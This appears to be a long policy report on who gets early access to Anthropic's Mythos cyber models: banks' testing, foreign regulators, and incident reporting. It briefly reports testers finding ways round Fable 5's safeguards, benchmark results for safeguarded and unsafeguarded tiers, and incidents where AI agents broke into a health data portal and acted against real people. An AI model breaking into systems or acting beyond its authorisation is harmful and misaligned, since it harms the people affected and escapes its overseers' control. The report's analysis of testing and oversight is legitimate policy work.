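Energy, health, water and telecoms operators got early access mostly through Anthropic. The first Glasswing group included few of them, so Anthropic focused on them when it added about 150 organisations in June. It estimated that a major attack on most of the new members could affect more than 100 million people. The new group covered more than 15 countries, and many of its members were vendors whose code other organisations depend on. Anthropic didn't name the new members in its announcement.

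By that measure, a hospital serving 40,000 people has little chance of joining, although the company that makes its patient-records software might be able to. Section 2 of the order did tell CISA to help state and local authorities and operators "such as rural hospitals, community banks, and local utilities" get security tools, including covered frontier models where appropriate. But it gave them no right to a model and no money. It also told the White House budget office to look for grants for applicants developing ways to use AI to detect flaws, but few rural hospitals do that work.

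Anthropic's Defense Access tier, which is open to regional hospitals and municipal utilities, is the most concrete route to early access so far. It may help an operator investigate an attack or check its own systems. It will help less with flaws in products the operator bought, because the operator usually can't rewrite them. A water utility with one computer technician probably needs someone to tell it which three updates to install this week and what to do about a pump controller it can't update. Gold Eagle could provide that advice if it worked well.

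### Who gets to choose

Anthropic picked the first members by its own criteria, but US officials soon became involved. They reportedly opposed one expansion in April and later approved a list of 111 organisations for Mythos. EO 14409 then invited developers and the government to choose trusted partners together, after the government's own period of access. Anthropic now reviews applicants for its top tier with the government.

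Anthropic and the government each have information the other needs. Anthropic can see how a customer uses its models, and officials may know that a foreign intelligence service has ties to an applicant. But Anthropic has a commercial interest in whom it admits, and the government may favour its friends or keep out foreign companies. A security firm outside Glasswing had to compete for months with CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, which had Mythos from the start. Rejected applicants would benefit from a way to appeal.

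The usual objection to wider access is that it would also help attackers. Every new member adds employees who could misuse the model and accounts that someone could steal, and outsiders reportedly got into Mythos even while membership was small. Anthropic eventually wants to give access to hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers, but in June it said that no developer it knew of had strong enough safeguards.

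The October tiers partly address this objection. Anthropic tested them on CyScenarioBench, a set of simulated multi-step attacks. The Defense Access version blocked 46 of 50 attempts. The Red Team version blocked none and completed 34, the same success rate as the model with no safeguards. Anthropic can therefore grant access to the lowest tier fairly freely, but the safety of the higher tiers depends almost entirely on choosing the right customers and monitoring what they do.

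The backlog is a reason to favour organisations that can fix the code they scan. Software makers can do this with their own code, but another organisation scanning other people's code will mostly add to the backlog. Giving more software makers early access, and paying for more people to repair open-source code, would probably protect a rural hospital better than giving the hospital a model.

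## Why were banks asked to test Mythos, and what did they do?

On 7 April 2026, the day Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Federal Reserve Chair Jerome Powell called the heads of the largest US banks to the Treasury. They warned the bankers about the model and reportedly encouraged them to run it on their own systems. At least five big banks tested it. According to unnamed people, it found hundreds or thousands of flaws, mostly minor, some of which an attacker could combine into something serious. Fixing the flaws has been harder than finding them. Supervisors in Canada, Britain and the euro area also told their banks to prepare, although many of those banks couldn't get access to Mythos.

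### The meeting at the Treasury

Many of the chief executives were already in Washington for a board meeting of the Financial Services Forum, which lobbies for the biggest lenders, when officials called them to the Treasury, according to OODA Loop's *Powell, Bessent discussed Anthropic's Mythos AI cyber threat with major U.S. banks*. Bloomberg's *Bessent Urgently Summons Bank CEOs Over Anthropic’s New AI* (2026) names five of them: Jane Fraser of Citigroup, Ted Pick of Morgan Stanley, Brian Moynihan of Bank of America, Charlie Scharf of Wells Fargo and David Solomon of Goldman Sachs. Jamie Dimon of JPMorganChase couldn't attend, though his was the only bank among Anthropic's named launch partners.

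The guest list comes from unnamed people, but Kevin Hassett, the White House's chief economic adviser, confirmed the meeting on Fox News. He said Bessent and Powell "went through the cyber risks to make sure that they were aware of them", according to Claims Journal's *Bessent, Powell Warned Bank CEOs About Anthropic Model Risks, Sources Say* (2026). The Federal Reserve declined to comment and the Treasury didn't respond.

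Hassett also said on television that Anthropic had agreed to hold back the model's public release "until our officials have figured everything out". Anthropic describes that decision as its own, so Hassett may have been imprecise.

Press accounts of the meeting say officials both warned banks about Mythos and encouraged them to use it, but the warning is better supported. Sources told Bloomberg and Reuters that officials wanted banks to understand the risks from Mythos and similar models and to take precautions, and Hassett's account matches theirs. The encouragement comes from a later Bloomberg story, which Insurance Journal ran as *Wall Street Banks Try Out Anthropic’s Mythos* (2026). Its unnamed sources said officials urged the banks to run Mythos against their own systems, without citing any specific threat to a financial institution. In his quoted remarks, Hassett doesn't say that officials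 urged this.

Banks could act on the officials' warning with the staff and tools they already had, but they needed access to Mythos to act on the encouragement to test it. In April only Anthropic could provide that access, so the officials were sending the country's biggest banks to one supplier, whatever they intended. Wells Fargo, whose chief executive attended, isn't among the banks that Bloomberg and Reuters list as having access.

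### Why finance came first

Regulators class every bank at the meeting as systemically important, which means its failure could damage the wider financial system. If one of them can't send payments for an afternoon, other banks don't receive money they were counting on and may delay their own payments. Customers who hear about the problem may start withdrawing money from banks that are working normally. Some of Bloomberg's sources took Powell's presence as a sign that officials were worried about problems spreading this way, and that the meeting had nothing to do with the administration's quarrel with Anthropic.

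Large banks also run a lot of old software, and many of their core systems are written in COBOL, a programming language from 1959. Alenka Grealish of the research firm Celent says in American Banker's *'Knock on wood'* that break-ins to those systems are rare, but that an advanced model can read COBOL and quickly work out how to attack them. Some of the software is so old that its maker no longer issues fixes, so a bank that finds a flaw in it may have to replace the whole program.

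Many banks rent the systems that keep their accounts from the same few suppliers, so one flaw can expose many banks at once. Dimon told investors in April that banks were on the whole "rather well-protected", but that this wasn't true of everything they rely on.

Officials probably also had a practical reason for asking banks. The Federal Reserve has a network of examiners who know the large banks well, and officials could reach a large part of American banking by inviting half a dozen people. Hospitals or water utilities would have been much harder to reach this way.

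None of the examples Anthropic had published involved a flaw in a bank's own systems. The closest was a browser exploit that let a hostile website read data from another site, such as the victim's bank. So the officials were acting on what the model might find in banks' systems, and the banks had to search those systems for flaws themselves.

### How a bank tests its own systems

Two documents describe the work, though neither names a bank. The *Updated Sector Risk Advisory* from FS-ISAC, the finance industry's group for sharing information on threats, drew on members with access to frontier models. *Frontier AI cyber resilience*, from Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), reports what firms told the regulator.

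A bank that wants to test the software behind its payments first has to decide where to start. FS-ISAC and European supervisors both put internet-facing systems first because outsiders can reach them directly, so the bank might begin with its mobile app and the gateway that receives payment requests. To do this well, it needs an accurate list of its programs and the libraries inside them. Some firms told the FCA that AI testing had become a stress test of basics like these.

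The bank then isolates Mythos, for example by giving it a copy of the software on machines with no connection to the live system, because a model checking whether it could move money might actually move some. FS-ISAC advises members not to let a model hold passwords or act directly. The model should only propose an action, and separate software then checks whether the action is allowed, carries it out and logs it. A person has to approve anything destructive or financial. UK AISI's accident in August, when AI agents under test took action against real people, suggests this caution is justified.

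Banks need to take similar care with customer data. A bank can fill the test copy with invented accounts so that the model has no access to real ones. Anthropic's data-retention condition is another reason to leave real records out. The bank also has to search the code for passwords that programmers left in it.

Getting useful results takes preparation. Adam Meyers of CrowdStrike, a security company and Glasswing member, told Reuters that his team spent a weekend working out how to use Mythos before looking for bugs. Firms in the FCA review said that a model's value depended more on the controls, tools and expertise around it than on the choice of model.

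Next, specialists check the results. British firms reported that experts discounted a substantial proportion of the models' output. This doesn't necessarily conflict with the high accuracy Anthropic reports for its checked findings in open-source code, because a flaw can be real but useless to an attacker if something else in the bank's network blocks access to it.

Conversely, several minor flaws can add up to a major one. One flaw might reveal an employee's username, another might let someone guess passwords without being locked out, and a third might give ordinary staff accounts too much power. Banks usually fix flaws in order of severity, so all three could go unfixed for months. A bank with 1,000 minor flaws has 499,500 possible pairs and about 166 million groups of three. Most combinations are no use to an attacker, but no human team could examine them all. A model that is good at spotting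 the combinations likely to work changes which flaws the bank should fix first. Several firms told the FCA that they now give more weight to the damage a whole attack path could do than to each flaw's severity rating.

Repairs are the riskiest part for customers. Engineers have to test each patch and install it without interrupting payments, for example by updating a backup system first and switching over to it. Tal Kollender, who runs the security company Remedio, told American Banker that a patch installed in a hurry can cause new problems that force the bank to undo it, leaving the bank exposed again. Canada's bank supervisor suggests separating systems and restricting access when a bank can't patch immediately. FS-ISAC warns members not to assume that such measures are enough if a patch exists. Both positions are reasonable, as long as the bank treats these measures as temporary and still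 installs the patch.

When a problem is in a supplier's code, the bank usually has to report it and wait for a fix, and it may not have permission to test the product. Ryan Hildebrand of Bankwell, a small American bank, said the industry should focus on these vendors and that conversations with them had "barely started". FS-ISAC's *Sector Risk Advisory* warns that AI could expose weaknesses across many vendors that nobody had detected or understood, and recommends that banks join suppliers' programmes for early access to fixes where they can.

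### What the banks found

Three of the five banks have spoken publicly about Mythos. Dimon said in April that JPMorganChase was testing it. He said it created additional vulnerabilities but might later offer better ways to strengthen defences. Pick said Morgan Stanley was working with a beta version. Moynihan discussed Bank of America's repairs in October. Goldman Sachs and Citigroup also have access, according to Reuters.

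The most detailed account of the results is Reuters' *Anthropic's Mythos sends US banks rushing to plug cyber holes* (2026), which relies on unnamed sources. One said Mythos was finding "several hundred to thousands" of flaws with low to moderate ratings. It isn't clear whether that means at each bank or in total. Several sources said the model was expert at combining lower-risk weaknesses into a high-risk one. Within days, banks were patching some flaws that might previously have waited weeks, and two sources said banks might have to take systems offline more often.

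A senior bank regulator told Reuters that Mythos was as powerful as people had expected. The regulator's view is useful evidence because regulators have less reason than Anthropic to praise the model. But without figures for how many flaws an attacker could have used, outsiders can't tell whether the banks were in serious danger or just had a lot of overdue maintenance. Alexandra Mousavizadeh, who runs the research firm Evident, said big banks had told her they would need a year to make the necessary updates. If so, they expected to still be working on the updates when other companies had models as good as Mythos.

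### What it cost

Anthropic charged $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens for Mythos Preview, five times the price of its Opus 4.7 model. UK AISI allowed up to 100 million tokens for each attempt at its simulated company network. If 90% of those were input tokens, an attempt that used the full allowance would cost $3,500 at list price, and 1,000 such attempts would cost $3.5 million. That is a small expense for a giant bank. Anthropic's credits also covered some of the early use.

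Labour costs far more. Bank of America brought in about 1,000 contractors in the second quarter to help roughly 3,000 of its technical staff fix flaws that Mythos and other models had found, according to Faridi (2026), in *Bank Of America Engages Contractors To Address Software Weaknesses*. Moynihan disclosed this to CNBC on 14 October. He also said the bank had spent hundreds of millions of dollars in a quarter, but Kobie (2026), in *Bank of America hired 1,000 security consultants to address Mythos-spotted flaws*, notes that this included work on its controls against money laundering, so the software repairs alone cost less. If each contractor cost $100,000 a quarter, the 1,000 contractors would account for $100 million of the total.

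Smaller banks can't spend that much. Reuters reported that the large banks have been sharing some of their findings with them. The findings help a small bank that uses the same commercial software, but not one that has set the software up badly or written its own. Hildebrand argued that a small bank can compensate by making decisions faster, but Bijan Sanii of the engineering firm Inetco said that hundreds of fairly significant institutions were poorly protected and couldn't defend themselves against this threat.

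### Could a bank have said no?

Nothing that officials or banks have made public suggests that Bessent or Powell gave an order. In 2021 the Federal Reserve and other federal bank regulators adopted rules confirming that supervisory guidance doesn't have the force of law. A remark at a closed meeting carries even less legal weight than written guidance, so a bank could choose not to use Mythos without breaking any rule.

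Banks have good reason to listen to their supervisors. The Federal Reserve supervises the parent companies of all the banks at the meeting, and an office within the Treasury supervises their national banks. Regulators rate how well a bank is run, can act against unsafe practices, and require banks to hold capital against operational risks such as cyberattacks. A bank that ignored a personal warning from Powell and then suffered a break-in would have a hard time explaining itself. The encouragement to test Mythos has less force than the warning, because a bank could show that it took the danger seriously without buying Anthropic's product.

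A week later, the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell told clients in *Treasury Secretary and Federal Reserve Chair Warn Bank CEOs About Cybersecurity Risks* (2026) that companies should patch faster, check their software suppliers and limit access to their systems. It added that none of these measures was new. The advice reflects that the meeting made this work more urgent but did not change the banks' legal duties.

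At the end of May, federal regulators still had not followed up with formal written expectations, according to Pape (2026) in *ECB tells banks to speed tech fixes as AI shrinks the clock*. New York State's Department of Financial Services had already sent two letters to the firms it regulates on 21 May, one on the risks from frontier models and one on what to do when the threat of attack is unusually high, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NYDFS Issues Guidance on Frontier AI Cyber Risks, Heightened Cyber Threat Environments* (2026).

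An informal meeting let Bessent and Powell reach the biggest banks on the day of Anthropic's announcement, long before any regulator could have written a rule, but everyone else had to learn about it from the press. GARP (2026) quotes the Federal Reserve's vice chair as later saying that banks of all sizes had expressed concern about access to Mythos. Officials could have avoided much of the unfairness without losing speed by publishing a one-page summary the next morning.

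### Recommending a supplier the Pentagon called a risk

The Pentagon had designated Anthropic a supply chain risk five weeks before the meeting. Even banks that did business with the military could test Mythos, because Judge Rita Lin had suspended Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's wider ban twelve days before the meeting.

Bessent and Powell encouraged banks to use Mythos, which suggests they did not believe that Anthropic wanted to sabotage the United States. A company with that aim would welcome the chance to have its model look for holes in the payment systems of the largest American banks. The Pentagon's and the Treasury's positions can still both be defended. The Pentagon said it feared interference during military operations, whereas a bank could run Mythos on a copy of its software and check every result, and no soldiers in the field would depend on the answer.

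The banks got a more practical reason to worry about depending on Anthropic in June, when the Commerce Department's export order cut Glasswing members off from the newer Mythos 5 for two weeks. FS-ISAC now advises banks to build testing procedures that work with several companies' models, which would also protect them from a supplier's technical failures or price rises.

### What other supervisors asked for

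Within days, on 10 April, officials from Canada's finance ministry and central bank met bank executives. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Canada’s banking regulator named Claude Mythos in a warning to banks* that the banking supervisor, OSFI, warned banks' technology chiefs about Mythos that month in an email made public under access-to-information rules. OSFI also used Mythos as its example in a public bulletin, *Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which warned that institutions that don't use AI for defence could fall further behind attackers who do.

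In Britain, the Bank of England, the FCA and the Treasury issued a joint statement on 15 May. They judged that current models already surpass a skilled practitioner at hacking, and that firms should be able to repair flaws faster and in larger numbers. They also suggested that firms check their insurance. In a footnote, they explained that the statement isn't meant to create new expectations. *United Kingdom* (2026), by the law firm Baker McKenzie, nevertheless calls it a "clear supervisory signal" about how firms should apply the existing rules. In June an industry group that works with the authorities said repair times might have to shrink from weeks to days, according to A&O Shearman's *CMORG guidance on frontier AI and cyber resilience* (2026).

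The European Central Bank (ECB) made the firmest demand. On 7 July it wrote to the banks it supervises directly, of which there are 110 (Euronews, *ECB tells Europe's biggest banks to prepare for AI-powered cyber threats*, 2026). The letter, from the chair of the ECB's supervisory board, told each bank to submit an action plan by 31 October with named responsibilities, resources and deadlines (Buch, *Addressing AI-enabled cybersecurity threats*, 2026). Buch based this on the Digital Operational Resilience Act, an EU law that already covers banks' technology risks. To free up staff, she postponed an annual questionnaire on technology risk from September to February 2027 and offered to consider moving some inspections.

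| | Canada | Britain | Euro area |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date (2026) | April | 15 May | 7 July |
| Main request | Faster patching, current inventories, tested backups | Faster repairs at scale, informed boards, control of supplier risks | A written action plan by 31 October |
| Legal weight | Measures that banks "can consider" under existing guidelines | No new expectations | Existing EU law, with supervisors checking progress |
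| Using AI for defence | Recommended for detecting and responding to attacks | Firms should consider it | Optional, after a risk assessment and with human oversight |

For Asia, Buch's letter refers banks to an advisory on frontier models from Singapore's Cyber Security Agency, a national cybersecurity body, not a bank supervisor.

American officials reportedly told banks to run Mythos on their own systems, but none of the requests in the table includes that instruction. Many of the banks would have struggled to comply because they had no access to the model. Anthropic said in mid-April that British financial institutions would have it within a week, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Plans to Bring Mythos to UK Banks Within the Next Week* (2026). At the end of May, however, Bank of England Governor Andrew Bailey said British banks still hadn't worked out access, GARP reported. Eurozone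 banks were also still excluded when the ECB sent its letter, according to Cyprus Mail's *ECB gives eurozone banks four months to counter AI cyber threats* (2026). Pape's *ECB tells banks* (2026) notes that the ECB's order also covered the European units of JPMorganChase, Goldman Sachs, Citigroup and Morgan Stanley. Those units could have an advantage over local competitors if their parent companies share what Mythos has found.

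Banks without Mythos can still fix the weaknesses they know about. Buch told banks to deal without delay with those that inspectors had already identified, including in a cyber stress test in 2024. *ECB finds cyber and ICT weaknesses at most EU banks* (Walker, 2026) reports that in November the ECB's annual review found cyber and technology deficiencies at 92% of lenders. For those banks, a model that finds thousands more flaws would be most useful for working out which of the known ones an attacker could combine. Otherwise it would mainly add to a list of flaws that they are already too slow to fix.

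## What do other governments get to see?

Other governments see less of unreleased models than the US government does, and the US government can influence what they see. The UK AISI has tested many leading models before release, but only because developers let it. In September 2026 the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from the UK AISI until US agencies had reviewed them, then dropped the request in October. EU law obliges developers to hand over documents, and since August 2026 the EU can enforce that law with fines. China's government can block a chatbot's public release, but it mostly checks what the chatbot says.

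| | Britain | European Union | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| What officials get before release | Use of the model, if the developer agrees | Notice of a very large model, then a risk report by launch day | Test results, details of training data and filters, and a trial of the service |
| Legal basis | Voluntary agreements | AI Act and a code of practice | Rules on generative AI from 2023 |
| Power over release | None | Can restrict or withdraw a model on the market | No public launch without approval |
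| Main worry | Hacking, weapons, loss of control | The same, plus large-scale manipulation | Illegal and politically forbidden content |

### Britain: access by agreement

In *Artificial intelligence update*, Britain's AI minister told Parliament that part of the institute's job is to work with developers on security "before models are released" (Narayan, 2026). The public knows little about what the developers have promised in return. The government's memorandum of understanding with OpenAI, signed in July 2025, commits both sides to sharing more technical information with the institute, but it is voluntary and not legally binding.

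The government also won't say which developers have given the institute access to their models. In January 2026 a member of Parliament noted that Google DeepMind had given the institute its Gemini 3 model before release, and asked whether OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta had done the same with their latest models. Narayan replied that the government gives no "running commentary", according to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). When another member asked about xAI's Grok in March, Narayan cited "commercial and security sensitivities" (Parallel Parliament, 2026). This secrecy may protect companies' launch plans, but it also lets a developer refuse the institute access without the public finding out.

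No statute backs any of this. Before the institute changed its name in February 2025, ministers said they would put it on a statutory footing and consult on binding rules for the most powerful models, according to SCL's *UK government publishes response to Science, Innovation and Technology Committee report*. But in July 2025, when asked whether the institute would get statutory powers, a minister answered that most AI systems should be regulated "at the point of use", according to Parallel Parliament's *AI Security Institute* (2025). Under that approach, a health regulator would look at how a hospital uses a model, which doesn't help anyone who wants to test the model before it is deployed.

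The Fable 5 launch in June 2026 made the gap more visible. A member of the House of Lords complained that the institute had found ways round the safeguards of Fable 5 and Mythos, but Anthropic had released the model "regardless". The member wanted the institute to have the power to delay or prevent such launches. The minister confirmed that the institute had tested both models before launch, according to Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence*. In August, Narayan defended voluntary testing but did not rule out legislation, according to eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* (2026).

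The House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee was blunter in November. Its *Guardrails for growth* (2026) listed the lack of statutory powers for model access among ten "critical gaps" in Britain's arrangements, and noted that voluntary cooperation doesn't guarantee that a company will act when its own safety assessment differs from the institute's.

Voluntary access has worked better than these complaints suggest. *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) reports that the institute has identified dozens of vulnerabilities in frontier models before their release. Developers get free expert testing, and they have let the institute use models with the safeguards switched off. A company that resented the process might refuse or delay that access. But the arrangement rests on the assumption that only the developer has to agree.

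### The "US first" request

In early September 2026 Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 without giving it to UK AISI first. This was the first time Anthropic had left the institute out of its pre-release tests, according to *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* (Kelly, 2026). Anthropic's announcement said that only "a set of U.S. organizations" could use the model, and that the company was working with the US government to add partners at home and abroad.

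A likely explanation, which Politico reported on 24 September, is that the White House cyber office, ONCD, had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with the British institute until the US government had tested them. In *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*, Stan (2026) relays a senior administration official's statement to Politico that the White House wanted to make sure US systems were secure before partners got the models. The official also pointed out that the developers are American, and said it was standing policy for the US to review new frontier models before anyone else.

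A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg the next day. Both companies declined to comment, and the White House did not respond to questions. The institute's director, Henry de Zoete, acknowledged that it had no access to Anthropic's model. The request came to light in a busy week for testers. The two companies had launched several other models on 22 September, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Sol (Kelly, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*).

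The claim that this had always been the policy seems inconsistent with earlier testing. British and American testers evaluated Claude 3.5 Sonnet together in 2024, and both tried to break Fable 5's safeguards before its launch in June 2026. US agencies may have had Fable 5 a little earlier, which would make the official's statement technically true. But British testers still got Fable 5 before the public did, whereas they did not get Mythos 5.1.

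The administration reversed itself within weeks. On 11 October the Telegraph reported that American developers could again give the British government early access, according to a Reuters story in The Straits Times, *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026). Representatives of President Trump, OpenAI and Anthropic did not immediately comment. Butcher's *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (2026) says the Telegraph also reported that Narayan had lobbied behind the scenes and that the change covered Google DeepMind as well as OpenAI and Anthropic. Butcher writes that the White House had "ordered" the companies to stop sharing, while Politico and Reuters describe a request. The difference was probably small for a company that had lost two models to an export order in June.

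Cavanaugh and Camilleri put the interruption at 17 days, the time between the Politico and Telegraph stories. If Anthropic held back Mythos 5.1 for the same reason, British testers were shut out for more than a month. UK AISI has since published results for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, so it evidently has leading models to test again, though the results don't show when it received them.

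The White House could make the same request again, and it would not have to name Britain. The US framework for early access is still secret, and *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) lists as an unknown whether it stops developers from sharing models with foreign governments. CNBC reported in July, according to The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access*, that the administration was dictating which organisations could join Anthropic's and OpenAI's early-access programmes, although the White House called participation voluntary.

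Britain can't easily replace what it would lose. Oxford researchers told Parliament in July that the country hosts about 4% of the world's AI computing capacity but has sovereign control over only about 0.1% (Oxford Martin School, *Oxford researchers warn Parliament that the UK cannot rely on access*, 2026). A British law could make testing a condition of selling a model in Britain, but it couldn't exempt an American company from US export controls. Anthropic would have needed a US licence to let British testers use Fable 5 during the June order, because the order covered every foreign national.

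### The European Union: documents first

The EU relies on legislation. Its AI Act has applied to new general-purpose models since 2 August 2025, and the European Commission's AI Office supervises the companies that make them. The strictest duties apply to models with "systemic risk", meaning models capable enough to do serious harm across the EU. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if training it took more than 10<sup>25</sup> arithmetic operations. That is a tenth of the threshold in President Biden's 2023 order, so the European rule covers more models.

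A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks after a model reaches the threshold, or after the developer learns that it will. The developer must also test the model (including by attacking it), reduce the risks it finds, protect the model from theft and report serious incidents. It must keep technical documentation ready for the AI Office, but the Act requires it to provide this only on request.

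The code of practice, which the Commission published in July 2025, specifies the timing. Signing is voluntary, but a company that doesn't sign has to show in some other way that it obeys the Act. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google signed, while Meta refused. Signatories write a general safety framework and send it to the AI Office within five business days of finalising it. They also write a report for each new model, explaining what the model can do, how they tested it, what outside evaluators found and why they consider the remaining risk acceptable.

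The AI Office gets that report by the time the model goes on the market. If the company is acting in good faith and sends a shorter interim version, it can deliver the full report up to 15 business days later. Suppose the developer of Heron, the imaginary model due for public release on 31 March 2027, realised on 1 October 2026 that training would pass the threshold. The Commission would hear of Heron by 15 October. It might then receive nothing more until launch day, five and a half months later, which would leave officials no time to study the risk report before Europeans started using the model.

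The code also lets a company black out parts of the report if its own country's national security laws require it. An American developer whose model scored alarmingly high on the NSA's classified benchmark might therefore have to leave out the result European officials would most like to see.

Until August 2026 the Commission had no way to punish a company that ignored these duties. Since 2 August it has been able to:

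- demand documents and information;
- evaluate a model itself, or appoint experts to do so, with access that can extend to source code;
- require a company to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model;
- fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

For a company with a turnover of €40 billion, the maximum fine would be €1.2 billion. These powers are strong on paper, and unlike the export controls on Fable 5, they come with a published procedure. But the AI Office can evaluate a model only when documents aren't enough to judge whether the company is complying, or when it is investigating a systemic risk. The Act also exempts research, testing and development before a model reaches the market. The Commission therefore probably can't insist on testing a model before its release, whereas Britain's institute usually gets to do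 so even though it has no legal power.

### Europe's attempts to get Mythos

Claude Mythos Preview showed the limits of this system early. When Anthropic announced the model in April 2026, the Commission's enforcement powers were still four months away. It was also debatable whether the duties applied, since they begin when a company places a model on the EU market. Anthropic had given Mythos to about 50 organisations, whose named launch partners were all American, and could have argued that it had sold nothing to anyone in Europe. The Commission could have responded that some of those partners employ engineers and serve customers in Europe, and that supplying a model to business users counts even without a public launch.

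European officials mostly had to request access. In May, Axios' *AI executive action stalled by infighting* (2026) reported that European governments were seeking access to models like Mythos for their own security testing. They had little success for at least the first three months. Anthropic widened its programme in June to organisations in more than 15 countries, but euro area banks still lacked Mythos in July, when the European Central Bank told them to prepare for attacks by such models.

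Those governments also wanted something from Mythos that the AI Act doesn't provide. The Act lets the AI Office check whether a developer has handled its model's risks properly. A cybersecurity agency wants to run the model on its own country's networks and find vulnerabilities before someone else does, and nothing in the Act obliges a company to supply a model for that. Even with full enforcement powers, the Commission would have obtained only documents and perhaps an evaluation, and the defenders of a Dutch port or a Polish power station would still have had to wait for Anthropic to select them for access.

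The Commission's new powers could also backfire in a dispute with Washington. Suppose the AI Office demanded access to a model that the White House wanted to keep in American hands. The developer could avoid breaking either government's rules by not offering the model in Europe. European companies would then have to defend themselves without it, against attackers who might have stolen it or built something similar.

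### China: approval before a public launch

Of the three systems, only China's requires approval before release. Under interim measures that took effect on 15 August 2023, a company that wants to offer a generative AI service able to influence public opinion or mobilise people must complete a security assessment and file its algorithm with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the national internet regulator. In practice, this covers chatbots and similar services open to the public in mainland China.

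The company first tests its own service. It then sends the results to the regulator's provincial office, along with information about its training data, its list of blocked keywords and its test questions. Provincial officials try the service themselves before passing the file to the national regulator, which publishes a list of approved services. By the end of 2024, 302 services had completed the process.

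A technical standard from February 2024 shows what the officials were looking for. It lists 31 risks, starting with content that violates "core socialist values", such as calls to overthrow the political system. Other items cover discrimination, commercial violations, infringements of people's rights and unreliable answers. The company needs a bank of at least 2,000 test questions. When assessors draw 1,000 of them, the service must answer at least 90% acceptably. It must also refuse at least 95% of the questions it is supposed to refuse, and no more than 5% of those it is supposed to answer. That last limit stops a company from passing with a chatbot that refuses to discuss politics or history at all.

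British and American testers examine what a model could do for an attacker, often with its safeguards removed, while Chinese assessors mainly examine what an ordinary user will read on the screen. The Chinese standard directs developers to watch for long-term dangers such as malware and biological weapons but sets no pass mark for them, so a model could pass with excellent scores while being very good at breaking into computers.

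The rules also don't apply to a company that develops a model without offering it to the public in mainland China. If a Chinese developer built something like Mythos and gave it only to selected companies, it would probably not have to file anything under these rules. The filing system wasn't designed to warn officials about such a model, though they may well learn about it anyway, since the state has many other ways to question a technology company.

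### Agreements with Japan and Australia

Cavanaugh and Camilleri write that governments in ten other countries have set up bodies similar to the British institute, but that having an institute doesn't guarantee access to models. Anthropic signed a memorandum of cooperation with Japan's AI Safety Institute in October 2025 to work on methods for evaluating models. In 2026 it signed one with the Australian government, under which it is to share findings about new models' abilities and risks and take part in joint evaluations. These agreements are closer to briefings than to a right of early access, and Japan and Australia would be as exposed as Britain to a request from the White House.

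### One first tester, or several?

The White House has a reasonable argument for going first. Every extra tester is another place from which a spy could steal a model or a list of unrepaired flaws, and testers often hold versions with fewer safeguards than the public one. The US government also knows classified information about attacks that it may not want to share, even with Britain. And a developer a few weeks from launch has a limited number of engineers to set up access, explain the model and answer testers' questions, so working with one government is faster than working with five.

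UK AISI's own testing accident, which it disclosed in August, slightly strengthens the security argument. A cautious American official could cite it as a reason to limit who handles the most capable models. But American developers had similar accidents over the summer, so the same official would also have to worry about testing in the United States.

Speed is a weaker reason, because governments can test at the same time, as the British and American institutes did in 2024. Testing in sequence takes longer. If British testers had to wait for a full 30-day US review of Heron that began on 1 February 2027, they would have four weeks to test before the public launch on 31 March. If the developer then decided to launch as soon as the US review ended, the British testers would have no time to test the model before its release.

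A second team also finds things the first one misses. If each team independently has a 60% chance of finding a particular jailbreak, there is an 84% chance that at least one of them will find it. The real gain is smaller because testers share methods. Evaluators in the United States already use Inspect, the British institute's free testing software, so a blind spot in Inspect could affect both teams. But the teams have different specialists and private test questions, and before the Fable 5 launch it was the British team that made progress towards a universal jailbreak.

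The NSA defends American networks and also breaks into foreign ones, so if it tests a new model first, it has a reason to keep quiet about some of the flaws the model finds. Britain's intelligence services have the same reason, so adding one close ally doesn't remove the problem. It does make a flaw harder to keep secret, because both governments would have to agree to stay silent.

Allies run the same software as Americans. A flaw in Linux exposes a hospital in Leeds as much as a hospital in Ohio. The US government can't have such a flaw fixed only for Americans, because a public patch also shows attackers what to exploit abroad. An American head start makes more sense for weaknesses in the government's own networks, which officials can often repair without telling anyone else.

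The public also loses information when Britain has to wait. CAISI has stopped publishing its research, so UK AISI is now the main government source of detailed results on what these models can do. If only American agencies had tested a new model by its launch, the British government and American voters would both have to trust the US government's assessment of how dangerous it was.

The security argument supports a short list of testers with strict rules on storage and staff. Both governments treated Fable 5 this way. The argument could also justify giving US agencies a few days' head start to protect their own systems. The September request went further, because the reported version set no deadline for the American review. A developer that complied with the request could have launched a model worldwide before its closest foreign testers had seen it. Anthropic's customers in the United States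 had already seen this happen with Mythos 5.1.

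## Who tells governments about incidents and discoveries?

The AI company usually tells them, and it mostly chooses when. In autumn 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI told the US government that they had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet, and officials issued a public warning on 2 December. In June an OpenAI agent, a model that carries out computer tasks by itself, broke into an Australian health data portal, but Australia's government didn't hear about it until September. Neither report was about a model's launch, so a review before release could easily have missed both.

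### How people normally report a flaw

Anthropic handles flaws like the one in wolfSSL through coordinated vulnerability disclosure, an established practice among security researchers. The finder reports the flaw privately to the software's maker, allows time for a fix (often 90 days), and then publishes the details. Secrecy keeps the flaw from attackers in the meantime, and the deadline discourages the maker from ignoring it. If several companies need to fix the flaw, a coordinator such as the CERT Coordination Center, which also works for Gold Eagle, can help them agree on a publication date.

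Governments are not guaranteed early notice of security flaws. After researchers found the Meltdown and Spectre flaws in computer processors in 2017, Intel spent months working on fixes with other companies. It told the US government's cyber response team only after news of the flaws leaked in January 2018.

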